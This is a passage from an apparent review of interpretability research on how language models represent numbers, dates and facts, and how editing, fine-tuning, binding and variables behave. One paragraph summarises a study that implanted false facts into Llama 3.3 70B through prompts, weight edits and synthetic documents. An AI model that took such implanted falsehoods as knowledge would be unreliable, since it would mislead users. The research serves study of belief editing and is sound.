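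The vectors therefore need a second component to identify the number. In theory, that component doesn't have to be curved, because a straight line that misses the origin would also work. But the trained model had a curved one, and a similar curve appeared even when the researchers gave the output layer constants that would have let a ray work. The researchers suggest that the curve may reflect properties of the data.

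They took p to be the first principal component of the trained vectors, which accounted for 70% of the variation. In an order patch, they replaced a number's component along p with that of a larger number. In a readout patch, they replaced everything else. Suppose the model reads 300, 500, 400 and 700, and the researchers patch the 500 with components from 900. If the two components are fully independent, the outputs should be:

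| Patch | After 300 | After 500 | After 400 | After 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 500 | 500 | 700 |
| Order only | 300 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Readout only | 300 | 900 | 900 | 700 |
| Whole vector | 300 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

With the order patch, 500 keeps its name but beats 700. With the readout patch, it appears as 900 but still loses to 700.

The trained model came fairly close to this pattern, though it did not fully separate the two jobs. Order patches transferred the order at only 40% of the relevant positions and the identity at under 1%. Readout patches transferred the identity at 92% and the order at under 3%. Replacing the whole vector transferred both almost perfectly. Order patches failed most often when the competing numbers were close together, because attention then spreads over both instead of picking one.

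In the same model, a linear probe read the numbers accurately without finding the order direction, which controls the comparison. The probe recovered the numbers from their vectors with an R² of 0.981, but its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.216 with the order direction, which puts the two about 78 degrees apart.

The model has only one layer and uses one vector for both jobs, so it can only show that such a division is possible. A large model might separate the jobs in other ways, such as by using different vectors at different tokens.

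### One shape, different uses

Set side by side, the studies disagree less than their titles suggest.

| Task | Model | Intervention | What the answer depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking lines | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Replace the count in six dimensions | A curve that attention heads rotate |
| Naming a day or month, layer 28 | Llama 3.1 8B | Steer along a curve or a straight line | Position on the curve of answers |
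| Predicting the next random number | Llama 3.2 1B | Steer along a curve or a straight line | Position on the curve of distributions |
| Adding months, layer 18 | Llama 3.1 8B | Patch between months and sums | Circles for numbers, not for months |
| Finding the larger number | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Patch one direction | Order along a line |
| Finding the largest so far | One-layer model | Patch order or identity | A line for order, the rest for identity |

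Much of the variation follows from what each task requires. To find the larger of two numbers, a model needs only their order, so a straight line is enough. To detect that a line of text has about five characters left, it needs a signal that peaks at a particular difference, which a rotated curve can provide. In the one-layer model, the dominant order direction disappeared when Hindupur, Fel and Ba changed how attention compares vectors. The operation a model performs therefore helps determine which part of a shape it uses.

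The layer where researchers intervene also matters. The two studies of months in Llama 3.1 8B used almost the same questions but intervened ten layers apart. At layer 18, the model is adding numbers. By layer 28, it has converted the sum to a month, and the circle has reappeared. Steering around that circle can change the answer smoothly even though the model didn't use the circle to add.

This also helps explain why Engels and colleagues were earlier able to change a model's answer by patching only the position on the month circle. Moving August to September's position would change the number that the model converts the month to from 8 to 9, and the later addition would then give a different answer. The position would matter because it identifies the month, whether or not the model uses the fact that the two months are neighbours.

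For the elements, the question is which properties of the spiral the model uses for which tasks. Lei and Cooper set an element's height and angle together in their patch and tested only the atomic number. An interchange intervention could instead replace only the group component in a prompt about magnesium with the one from aluminium. If the model uses that component, it should place magnesium in group 13 but still give its atomic number as 12 and call it lighter than calcium. If all three answers changed together, or none did, the angle on the spiral would be a convenient way to describe the activations, but the model would not be using it separately.

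## Whether new and corrected facts join the structure

A model may compute with a geometric structure and still store newly learned facts outside it. Suppose a model represents cities on an internal map and is then trained on a new town using only its distances to other towns. If training places the town on the map, the model should also be able to tell which towns lie to its north, even though no example mentioned directions. If training only adds the distances to a list, the model will be able to give those distances but nothing else about the town. Similarly, if correcting a fact about a town moves it on the map, the model's answers to related questions should change too.

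### A hundred invented cities

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, ran this experiment with a six-layer transformer. Its world was a flat map of 5,075 real cities. Each city's name was a random number, which gave no clue to its location. The training data contained only answers to seven kinds of question and never stated any coordinates.

| Task | Question |
|---|---|
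| Distance | How far apart are two cities? |
| Angle | What angle do three cities form? |
| Triangle area | How large is the triangle between three cities? |
| Perimeter | How long is the boundary of a shape with cities at its corners? |
| Compass | In which of eight directions does one city lie from another? |
| Inside | Does a city lie within the area that other cities enclose? |
| Crossing | Do the lines joining two pairs of cities cross? |

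After training on a million examples of each kind, the model could do all seven tasks, and a PCA plot of its activations for the cities looked like a map of the world.

Park then placed 100 invented cities, called Atlantis, in the middle of the Atlantic and taught the model about them by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Each run used 100,000 examples of a single task, all involving at least one Atlantis city, with some of the original data mixed in to prevent forgetting. None of the new examples contradicted what the model had already learned.

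For tasks with numerical answers, Park scored the improvement on questions about Atlantis as

log(e₀/e) / log(e₀/e*),

where e₀ is the model's error before fine-tuning, e its error afterwards, and e* its error on real cities. If the error fell from 1,000 to 100 and the error on real cities was 10, the score would be 0.5.

Models that learned about Atlantis through angles improved considerably on all the other tasks, while those that learned through distances improved only on distances. Yet the distances contained enough information to locate the cities, since three distances to known cities that aren't in a line determine a point on a map. On average, each Atlantis city appeared in at least 1,000 examples.

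Park also fine-tuned the model on all 21 pairs of tasks, expecting each pair to do as well as the better of its two tasks alone. Pairs that included distance consistently did worse than that. The distance examples were all true, but adding them made the model worse at using the new cities.

Park found a similar split with a linear probe, which he fitted to the coordinates of 4,000 real cities and then used to locate Atlantis. The probe's errors were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning data included distances as when it did not.

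The ocean location did not cause the probe's errors, because the probe located Atlantis's cities as accurately as any others when Park included them from the start of training. However, that model was trained on Atlantis in all seven tasks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of early training from that of training on many tasks.

### Where training writes a new fact

Park concludes that "modularity in the forward pass does not imply modularity in the backward pass". The forward pass computes the model's answer, and the backward pass computes how to change each weight to reduce the error. Even if a model can use one shared map for all its answers, training can reduce the error on a new city without adding the city to that map.

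For example, suppose a city's activation contains a map position x and another number z, which only the distance task uses. The model computes the distance as x + 3z, which is 10 too low because x is 10 too low. Gradient descent changes each number in proportion to its effect on the answer, so it raises x by 1 and z by 3. The distance rises by 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 and is now correct, but x has moved only a tenth of the way to its correct value. The model will still be wrong about the city in any task that relies on x alone.

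Park suggests that distance training uses "hidden spaces" of this kind, which neither PCA nor the probe detects. In support of this, the activations of models trained only on distances had little resemblance to those of models trained on other single tasks. In general, the more similar two tasks' activations were, the more fine-tuning on one task helped with the other. Park stresses that this is a correlation in small models and that the mechanism is unknown.

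If larger models behave similarly, we can't infer from the arrangement of known elements in Llama's activations where training would put a new one. A failure to integrate a new element also wouldn't show that the model had stored the original 50 separately, because the Atlantis model had an excellent map and some kinds of training still did not add to it.

### Editing one fact on a ring

Engineers can also correct a fact by changing a model's weights directly. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) treats a matrix W in one of the MLPs as a lookup table, in which a vector for the subject, the key k, retrieves a value. To change that value to v, a simplified version of the method would use

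W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k).

The edit also changes the value for any other key q by (v − Wk)(k · q)/(k · k), so whether it affects other facts depends on how similar their keys are to k. The table shows what would happen to the months after an edit to January.

| Month | Change if keys are at right angles | Change if keys lie on a circle |
|---|---|---|
| January | 100% | 100% |
| February | 0 | 87% |
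| March | 0 | 50% |
| April | 0 | 0 |
| July | 0 | −100% |

ROME adjusts the update to limit side effects, but no single update of this kind could change one month and leave all the others unchanged if the months' keys all lay in the same two dimensions.

*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2024) tested how such edits affect a network whose structure was known. The researchers arranged 2,048 invented entities in three different random orders, each forming a ring. For each ring, eight relations named the entities one to four steps away in either direction. A two-layer transformer trained on these facts recalled 94% to 99% of them. It did equally well on relations it had never seen stated directly but could work out from their opposites. Plots of its activations showed the rings.

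The researchers then used ROME to correct individual facts that the network had got wrong. After these edits, recall of all the facts fell by about 22 percentage points on average, even though the correct answers already fitted the rest of the ring and so should have been easy to absorb.

A second experiment replaced true facts with false ones. The table shows the effect on a ring that the editing method was supposed to protect. Distortion is the overall change in the distances between all pairs of entities, shown as a multiple of its value for a one-step edit.

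| Steps between the old and new answers | Change in recall, percentage points | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | −67 | 11.6 |
| 3 | −75 | 14.1 |
| 4 | −75 | 15.2 |

Moving one entity and leaving the rest in place would change only about 0.1% of the distances, but these edits disrupted the whole arrangement. The researchers call this effect representation shattering.

The damage suggests that the facts were connected, because editing one entry in a pure lookup table would not change the others. But the extent of the damage is weak evidence that the connections are meaningful. The corrective edits damaged all three rings about equally, even though the rings' orders are unrelated. A crowded lookup table in which unrelated facts have overlapping keys could show the same damage.

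The effect of distance is better evidence that the network had connected its facts. If the entities had arbitrary vectors, an answer four steps away would be no harder to write than one a single step away. Longer moves did much more damage, which implies that the network kept neighbouring entities close together and that the edit had to work against that order. But the network failed the test of consistent update, because correcting one fact damaged related facts that should have stayed intact.

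Nishi and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B. They made 36 edits to statements about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another, each moving the answer one to three months earlier. Larger moves broke up the circle of months more and lowered the model's score on a general reasoning test. The broken circle may not have caused the lower score, since the same weight changes could have harmed both.

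Later work supports the link between distortion and damage. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for several editing methods, larger distortions generally accompany less reliable edits and more harm to other facts, but a large distortion does not by itself mean that an edit has failed. *ManiEdit* (2026) proposes an editing method that tries to move a small part of the manifold and preserve the rest.

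Ordinary fine-tuning also causes damage. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught four models false facts, such as that Lyon is the capital of France, then checked facts up to five links away in a graph built from Wikipedia. About 36% of the answers that had been right became wrong, and facts about highly connected entities were the most vulnerable. Similarity between names explained very little of this. A general loss of accuracy would also turn right answers into wrong ones, so the difference between highly connected and obscure entities is more informative than the 36% figure.

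### Whether a correction reaches its consequences

RippleEdits, a standard benchmark, tests whether language models update consistently when a fact is changed. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME, after 100 separate edits to facts about well-known subjects. The edited models correctly answered 21% of questions about the new fact's logical consequences and 48% of questions that required combining the new fact with another.

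Some of this success may come from copying. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, found that almost a third of the benchmark's questions have answers that appear word for word in the edit. They scored these questions separately, using a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama.

| Method | Answer appears in the edit | Answer does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 12% | 9% |
| Further training on the new fact | 76% | 8% |
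| New fact placed in the prompt | 37% | 22% |
| PropMEND | 76% | 22% |

Training on the fact taught the model to repeat it, but did not help at all when the answer required another fact.

The model may not have known the other facts either, so Liu and colleagues built a second test around familiar ones. For example, they taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model that the fictional Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, then asked for the currency of the country where he was born. The model scored between 8% and 16% after editing with standard methods, compared with 8% without editing and 63% with the story in the prompt.

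PropMEND uses a second network that learns to adjust each weight update so that the model can also answer questions about what the new fact implies. It scored 64%, but only 18% when the questions involved entities and relations absent from its training. A larger version with more training data raised the first score to 98.5% but left the second at 18%. PropMEND had apparently learned to extend new facts to questions about familiar entities and relations, but not to insert them into a structure the model could use to answer any question.

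Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, traced the problem inside models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on a fact such as a person's new citizenship, the models named the country 97% to 100% of the time but answered only about 30% of questions that needed a further step, such as who the country's head of state is. Even with facts they already had, they answered only 51% to 54% of such questions without writing out the steps.

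To answer a question about "the country she is a citizen of", a model must first turn that phrase into an activation that represents the country. In Qwen2.5 7B, this activation was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of cases after fine-tuning, up from 23% before. After Shi replaced it with the activation the original model computes when it reads the new country's name, accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions rose from 21–28% to about 55%.

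The second step was therefore working. Fine-tuning had taught the model to output the country's name without changing the activation that later computation reads. As in Park's experiment, training had reduced the error without updating the representation that other answers depend on. Shi corrected this by adding a term to the training loss,

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²,

where h is the activation for the description and e is the original model's activation for the country's name. With this term, and another to protect similar facts, accuracy rose to between 62% and 71%, higher than for facts the models already had.

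He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, found that the depth of an edit also matters, because an edit in a late layer can supply the intermediate answer too late for the next step. Using redundant edits instead of a single one nearly doubled accuracy on two-step questions but made the edits less specific.

Letting a model write out its reasoning also helps. *EngramEdit* (2026) stores edits in a separate memory and, with written reasoning, reaches nearly three times the accuracy of the strongest competing method. This is useful in practice but is little evidence of connected storage, because a model that writes down the country can then look up its head of state as a separate entry.

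### From "A is B" to "B is A"

The reversal curse is the simplest case of a model learning a fact but not what follows from it. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on descriptions of fictional celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The model then had to choose the right name from four, given only the description. It was almost never right, which is worse than guessing, because it chose names that had come after a description in training. With all the training statements in the prompt, it was right almost every time.

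*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that a simplified model trained only on forward facts must fail on reverse queries. The model's weight matrix has a separate block for each direction, and this training fills the forward block but leaves the reverse block at zero.

A lookup table behaves this way. In a simple geometric memory, however, the score Φ(u) · Φ(v) is the same in both directions, so learning a fact would also store its reverse. The curse is therefore evidence that fine-tuned facts do not enter a memory of that kind. The evidence is not decisive, because Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that one-way training can produce a geometric arrangement even when it doesn't produce reliable retrieval.

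A fair test must also use a valid inverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the words does not always give one. For example, "Aluminium is a metal" does not imply that a metal is aluminium. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), however, reversal failure came from the order of the words in the training data, and training on both orders largely removed it. Misunderstanding inverses therefore does not seem to be the main problem.

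That fix may create either one fact that a model can use both ways or two facts. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models trained to fill in hidden parts of a statement, including the first item. This training greatly improved their performance on reversed questions, but accuracy fell to zero when the first item was never hidden.

| Facts | Model that reads in both directions | Left-to-right model trained on hidden words | Either model, first item never hidden |
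|---|---|---|---|
| Simple synthetic facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60% | 17% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86% | 45% | 0% |

The models could reverse a fact only if training had required them to recall the first item from the second. Their activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. In the left-to-right model, a linear probe couldn't tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably stored a fact and its reverse as separate entries, though the researchers did not test for a nonlinear connection.

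One exception is facts that belong to a larger body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues invented a hierarchy of 110 categories with nonsense names and described it in 2,200 short documents. After fine-tuning on these, Gemini answered reversed questions better than chance. The researchers suggest that other statements indirectly supported the reversed answers. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" may assign a higher probability to "eagles are a type of bird" if it was also trained on "eagles have wings." The months kept their order for a similar reason when Karkada and colleagues deleted every direct association between them. Pretraining data contains this kind of overlapping text about the elements, whereas most editing experiments add only a single sentence and its paraphrases.

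### Facts assembled from scattered clues

Models can sometimes infer a fact that no training example states. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) calls this inductive out-of-context reasoning, where a model finds a common pattern in its training data without seeing those data in the prompt. In the best-known demonstration, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on clues that were not enough individually to identify a hidden concept, and the models worked out the concept and used it in other tasks (described in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, 2025). In one test, a model fine-tuned on distances from an unnamed city to known ones could identify the city as Paris.

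This seems to contradict Park's result that a model does not learn where a city is from distances. But Paris already had a place among the model's other facts, so training only had to link a new name to it, while the Atlantis cities had no existing place. The models also differed greatly in size and training.

Other examples involve broad changes in behaviour. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites a model that learned to give nineteenth-century bird names and then acted as though it were living in that century. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations* proposes that in many such cases fine-tuning in effect adds one constant vector to the activations, which pushes the model towards a concept it already has. If so, these results show how widely an existing concept can influence a model's answers, but they are much weaker evidence that training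 can build a new structure from scattered facts.

### The same facts in the prompt

Models generally use a new fact better when it is in the prompt than when they learned it by fine-tuning, as the reversal and currency questions show. *New News* (2025) reports the same gap across models of several sizes. Shi's results suggest that this is because a country's name in the prompt leads the model to compute the activation that later steps need, whereas fine-tuning may never produce that activation.

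Researchers can narrow the gap by letting a model draw inferences from documents in its prompt, then fine-tuning it on those inferences. In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, this often worked better than putting the documents in the prompt. However, this method turns the consequences of facts into training examples, and a list of separate facts could store those consequences just as well.

A model abandons facts given in a prompt more easily than facts learned through fine-tuning, though. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of giving Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that cakes should bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F: putting them in the prompt, editing the weights with AlphaEdit, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents. Prompting and fine-tuning both influenced how the model did related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, but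 AlphaEdit mostly did not. When another model argued against the false facts, the prompted model often abandoned them, while the fine-tuned model usually defended them.

The best evidence in these studies that a new fact can spread widely comes from training on documents. Some of that spread may be recall, because the documents were based on detailed descriptions of a world in which the fact was true, and those descriptions included its likely consequences. The spread was also uneven. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

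Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, compared how Qwen3 8B represents false facts given in the prompt and false facts learned through fine-tuning. They translated the model's middle-layer activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "incorrect". These terms were common when the prompt contained a false fact, but not after the model was fine-tuned on documents that asserted it. The original model also usually named the prompt as its source. It could therefore use a prompted fact without treating it like the rest of its knowledge.

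Structure in a prompt can also be hard to use. Wurgaft and colleagues showed that a model's activations can form a map of a grid it has seen only in the prompt. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested whether models could apply such arrangements to a new task. Frontier reasoning models did better than open models, especially when the arrangement was a simple line, but even they did not fully solve the task.

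## Evidence for variables, binding and recombination

To pass the test of recombination, a model has to keep track of which item goes with which. Suppose a prompt says "The box holds magnesium, the jar holds calcium" and asks what is in the jar. Swapping the two elements changes the answer but not their positions on any spiral, line or sheet of elements. The model therefore can't work out which element is in the jar from those positions alone. It needs binding, a temporary link between each element and its container.

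### Tags that link pairs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, looked for such links in LLaMA and Pythia models. In a typical prompt, Alice lives in the capital of France, Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the question is which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model gives Alice and France matching tags, called binding IDs, and Bob and Thailand a different matching pair. In their account, the model answers a question about Bob by finding the country whose tag matches his.

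The tag is a vector that the model adds to the item's own vector. In a toy version, magnesium is (1, 2, 0), calcium is (4, 1, 0), and the tags for the box and the jar are (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1).

| Prompt | Magnesium | Calcium | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium in the box, calcium in the jar | (1, 2, 1) | (4, 1, −1) | (5, 3, 0) |
| Calcium in the box, magnesium in the jar | (1, 2, −1) | (4, 1, 1) | (5, 3, 0) |

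The first two numbers identify the element and never change, and the third gives its position. Adding tags works only while each element has its own token, because when elements share a token, the sum is the same for both prompts.

To isolate the tags in LLaMA 30B, Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations of the first and second countries in a prompt over many prompts, then subtracted the first average from the second so that the countries themselves cancelled out. They used this difference to swap the tags. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answer.

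| Tags swapped | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| People | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the geometry of the tags carries the binding. The same method would work even if every element had an arbitrary vector, so successful binding is not evidence for a spiral.

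The tags are fairly general. On a task with three people and three countries, tags taken from prompts about fruit gave 80% accuracy and tags from prompts about coloured shapes gave 71%, compared with 88% for the task's own tags and 33% for guessing. Tags from biographies gave only 47%, and the models used a different mechanism for one question-answering task. The pairings were new to the models, but all the words were familiar.

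The tags are also graded, unlike the labels in a computer program. Weighted mixtures of two tags usually work as tags too. However, when two tags lie close together, LLaMA 13B fails to distinguish them and its accuracy falls to about 50%, no better than guessing between two answers.

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) traces binding to a few directions that mainly encode the order in which items appeared, as if the tags meant "first" and "second". *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) proposes two alternatives to retrieval by order. When asked about the jar, a model could find the pair containing "jar" or follow a direct pointer to "calcium". The pointer works only if calcium appears in the prompt.

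### Variables for abstract rules

Unlike a tag, which connects particular items, a rule has to work for any item. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B two examples of a pattern and asked it to complete a third. The patterns followed one of two rules, ABA or ABB. Under ABA, for example, the model would see "lamp fish lamp" and "door cloud door", and should then continue "rope stone" with "rope". The researchers drew the words at random from Llama's vocabulary, so the model could not rely on which words usually go together. It was right 95% of the time.

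They traced the answer to three groups of attention heads. Heads in early layers mark each word as an A or a B according to which words in the example match. Heads in the middle layers use the examples to predict whether an A or a B comes next. Heads in later layers find the word that the predicted letter currently stands for and copy it to the output.

Yang and colleagues separated variables from words by comparing examples such as "lamp fish lamp" and "fish lamp lamp". Both end in "lamp", which is an A in the first and a B in the second. Patching the outputs of the early heads from one prompt into the other moved the model towards the answer that the other rule would give. Switching off the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Switching off the least important heads in the same layers did as much damage only when almost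 all of them were removed.

This is the closest match so far to Fodor and Pylyshyn's idea of an operation that responds to form. The early and middle heads give similar outputs for the same variable even when the words differ, so geometry encodes the role here too. But those outputs still partly reflect the particular words. Yang and colleagues accept that the variables are not perfectly abstract and suggest that this may be why language models reason better about some subjects than others.

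### Varied training and reversed roles

Fodor and McLaughlin objected that being a network does not guarantee systematic behaviour. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules to investigate what produces such behaviour. They measured how often swapping the vector for A with the vector for B made a network give the opposite rule's answer. A high rate means that the network relies on an abstract variable.

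| What the researchers varied | Flip rate with less variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | Near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 |
| Share of tokens that always had the same role | Near 0% with all of them | 98% with none |
| Size of vocabulary | 5% with 100 tokens | Close to 100% with 500 |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with two | 95% with ten |

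The networks with 200 examples had failed to learn the task. The networks with fixed roles are more revealing, because they scored near the maximum on new prompts in which each token kept its usual role. They could do this by learning which tokens are As and which are Bs.

Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so that tokens that had always been As now appeared as Bs. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and fixed roles failed. They had learned every token and both rules, and they handled other new prompts well, but they couldn't put a familiar token in an unfamiliar role. Networks with a larger vocabulary passed, even when all their tokens had fixed roles in training.

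Architecture mattered much less. Even a plain network without attention reached a flip rate of 100% when its training was varied enough. Fodor and McLaughlin were right that the design of a network doesn't guarantee variables, but varied data can produce them in very different designs. Networks with small vocabularies first solved the task without variables, then developed them with further training, long after their accuracy had levelled off.

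Statements of atomic number resemble the fixed-role condition. In "the atomic number of magnesium is 12", magnesium is always the element and 12 always the number, so a model can learn such facts without a variable for either role. Llama's training text as a whole is far more varied, and Llama could apply variables it learned elsewhere. But its success on the ABA task does not guarantee that it uses them for chemistry.

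### Counts that blur

Counting is a different test, because a count is a variable that has to change as the text goes on. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained small networks to read between 1 and 20 items and then produce the same number of responses. A programmer could solve this with one variable that goes up by one for each item and down by one for each response, with the program stopping when the variable reaches zero.

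Recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a running state, learned something close to this program. Grant and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a component of the state that behaved like the count. When they replaced it with the count from another sequence, the network usually produced the number of responses the program predicts.

The replacement failed more often when the counts were large or far apart. In a computer program, changing a variable from 3 to 17 is no harder than changing it from 3 to 4. Because of this difference, Grant and colleagues call the network's variables "symbol-like". People's judgements of number show similar effects of size and distance. The training data may be partly responsible for the effects in the network, since a network that counts to 20 passes through the small numbers every time.

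When the items and the responses used the same token, the recurrent networks still solved the task, but the standard method found no component that worked reliably as the count. A more flexible method found one that worked over 95% of the time, but the method did equally well with a different program, which keeps separate counts of items and responses. After seven items and three responses, the single-count program stores the difference, 4, while the other stores 7 and 3. Since 4 can be calculated from 7 and 3, a flexible enough method can find either program in the same network, so a good fit doesn't establish which one the network runs.

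Two-layer transformers recomputed the count from all the earlier tokens at each step instead of keeping a running count. Replacing their latest hidden state left the original answer unchanged in about 96% of trials. Llama is also a transformer, so counting correctly does not imply that it stores a count.

The researchers left 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training to test whether the networks could handle new numbers. Each lies between numbers the networks were trained on, so this test is easier than counting beyond 20 would have been.

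### Applying one correction to other words

An abstract variable should also let a model apply what it learns about one item to others. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, tested this with four nonsense words, such as "baf" and "teq". For each word, the model had to answer "left" or "right" and then saw whether it was correct. Occasionally, every correct answer reversed without warning. A model with a variable for the current rule could then make one mistake on "baf" and immediately change its answer for "teq", while a model that had learned the words separately would need to relearn each one.

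The researchers looked for this ability in the activations. Suppose switching from the first rule to the second moves "baf" from (0, 0) to (0, 3) and "teq" from (2, 0) to (2, 3). Both words move in the same direction, so a later layer can read the rule from the second number alone.

Zeng and Wang found a weaker version of this pattern. They trained a classifier to recognise the current rule from activations for two of the words and tested it on the other two. It was right 85% of the time in sessions where the model generalised from one mistake and 75% of the time in the rest. The directions were also closer to parallel in the successful sessions, scoring 0.50 rather than 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfectly parallel. A score of 0.50 corresponds to an angle of roughly 60 degrees, which is still far from parallel.

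They then trained the models further, using either ordinary next-token training on similar tasks or training that only made the directions more parallel.

| Further training | Sessions with generalisation | Accuracy on the next word after a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 45% |
| Parallel directions | 43.2% | 63% |
| Similar tasks | 76.1% | 77% |

The second row is the best evidence that the geometry helps. Applying this training only to the lower layers produced no clear improvement, while applying it only to the higher layers raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points, so extra training alone does not explain the gain. However, the method needs labels for the two rules, so it may also have taught the models to tell the rules apart. A comparison that separated the rules without making the directions parallel would settle this.

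The models could sometimes handle words they had never seen, but far from reliably. The percentage of sessions makes the difference look sharper than it is, because a session counts as generalising only if its accuracy is significantly above chance, which means at least 12 correct answers on 15 reversals. People generalised more often than the models, although Zeng and Wang excluded 17 of 58 human sessions for overall accuracy below 80%, a stricter filter than they used for the models.

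### The same dates in different shapes

Tiblias and colleagues found that the shape of a model's date representations changes with the question, which suggests that a single shape is not the whole of the model's knowledge about dates. Their prompts gave dates for three people and ended with an unfinished sentence that the model had to complete with a name. When the sentence was "The first person that took a bus was", the activations at the last token, arranged by the correct person's date, lay on a circle. When the sentence was about who was born in a particular season, the activations formed clusters.

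Tiblias and colleagues interpret this as the model reshaping its manifold to suit the task, and suggest that binding passes whole manifolds from token to token. The circle supports this because the unfinished sentence contains no date, so the information must have come from earlier in the prompt. The clusters are weaker evidence because a sentence such as "The only person born in spring is" already names the season, and activations could cluster by that word even if the model hadn't found anyone's birthday. This would also explain why the Qwen model had tidier season clusters than any of the Llama models, yet answered no better than chance.

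The researchers also added noise to the activations for the dates. In Llama 3.2 3B, noise in as few as two of the directions they had identified lowered accuracy, whereas the same noise in small random sets of directions had no detectable effect. The model evidently needs the information in those directions. But noise would also lower accuracy if the model only used the dates as keys in a lookup table, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the order of the dates. A circle of dates also can't supply the name, because the model still needs information about which person goes with which date.

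### Noisy symbols or an approximation

The best case for symbols comes from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. Smolensky, who proposed tensor products in the 1980s, is one of the authors. They tested whether a tensor-product formula can reproduce a network's activations, which is a demanding requirement. Writing E for the vector of a whole statement, the formula implies that

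E(magnesium in box, calcium in jar) − E(magnesium in box, sodium in jar) + E(potassium in box, sodium in jar) = E(potassium in box, calcium in jar).

An arbitrary vector for each statement would not obey this equation.

McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to seven language models, using the activation at the full stop after a list or sentence. This single vector has to hold several words and their order, which added tags can't do. They then trained a separate network to reconstruct the text from the real activations, and tested it on the formula's vectors. The network recovered every sentence like "The spy helped the poet". For more complicated sentences, it did better with the formula's vectors than with the language model's own. The researchers infer that the language model has the symbolic structure but implements it with noise, which the formula removes.

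They also replaced the activations of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, during tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar, and its behaviour stayed largely the same. Editing a vector could move "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the network then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This result is very hard to explain if the activation is only a collection of features.

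Two of the results are weaker evidence than they might seem. The formula worked for sentences with "scientist" as the subject even when the researchers had fitted it without any such sentences. This suggests that the models encode subjects consistently, but it doesn't test the models on a new combination, because their training data surely included sentences about scientists doing things. For the longer sentences, roles based on word order fitted much better than grammatical roles, so the structure at the full stop may be closer to a numbered list of words than to the nested clauses that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind.

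A symbolic system can be noisy, but its errors should not depend on what its symbols stand for. The voltages in a computer chip are noisy, for example, but a 0 doesn't turn into a 1 more easily because of what it represents. In several of the experiments, the errors did depend on content: similar tags were hard to tell apart, large counts were harder to transfer, variables kept traces of particular words, and some small networks failed when familiar tokens changed roles. These errors favour the view that networks approximate symbol processing, often very closely, and that the closeness depends on the training and the task. People's reasoning also depends on content, so the errors do not set language models apart from people.

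### Rules in the prompt and facts in the weights

These experiments all supplied the combinations in the prompt or in a network's current input, but Lei and Cooper's claim is about facts that Llama learned in training and stores in its weights. Feng and Steinhardt point out that a model must represent a new pairing in its activations, because its weights don't change while it processes a prompt.

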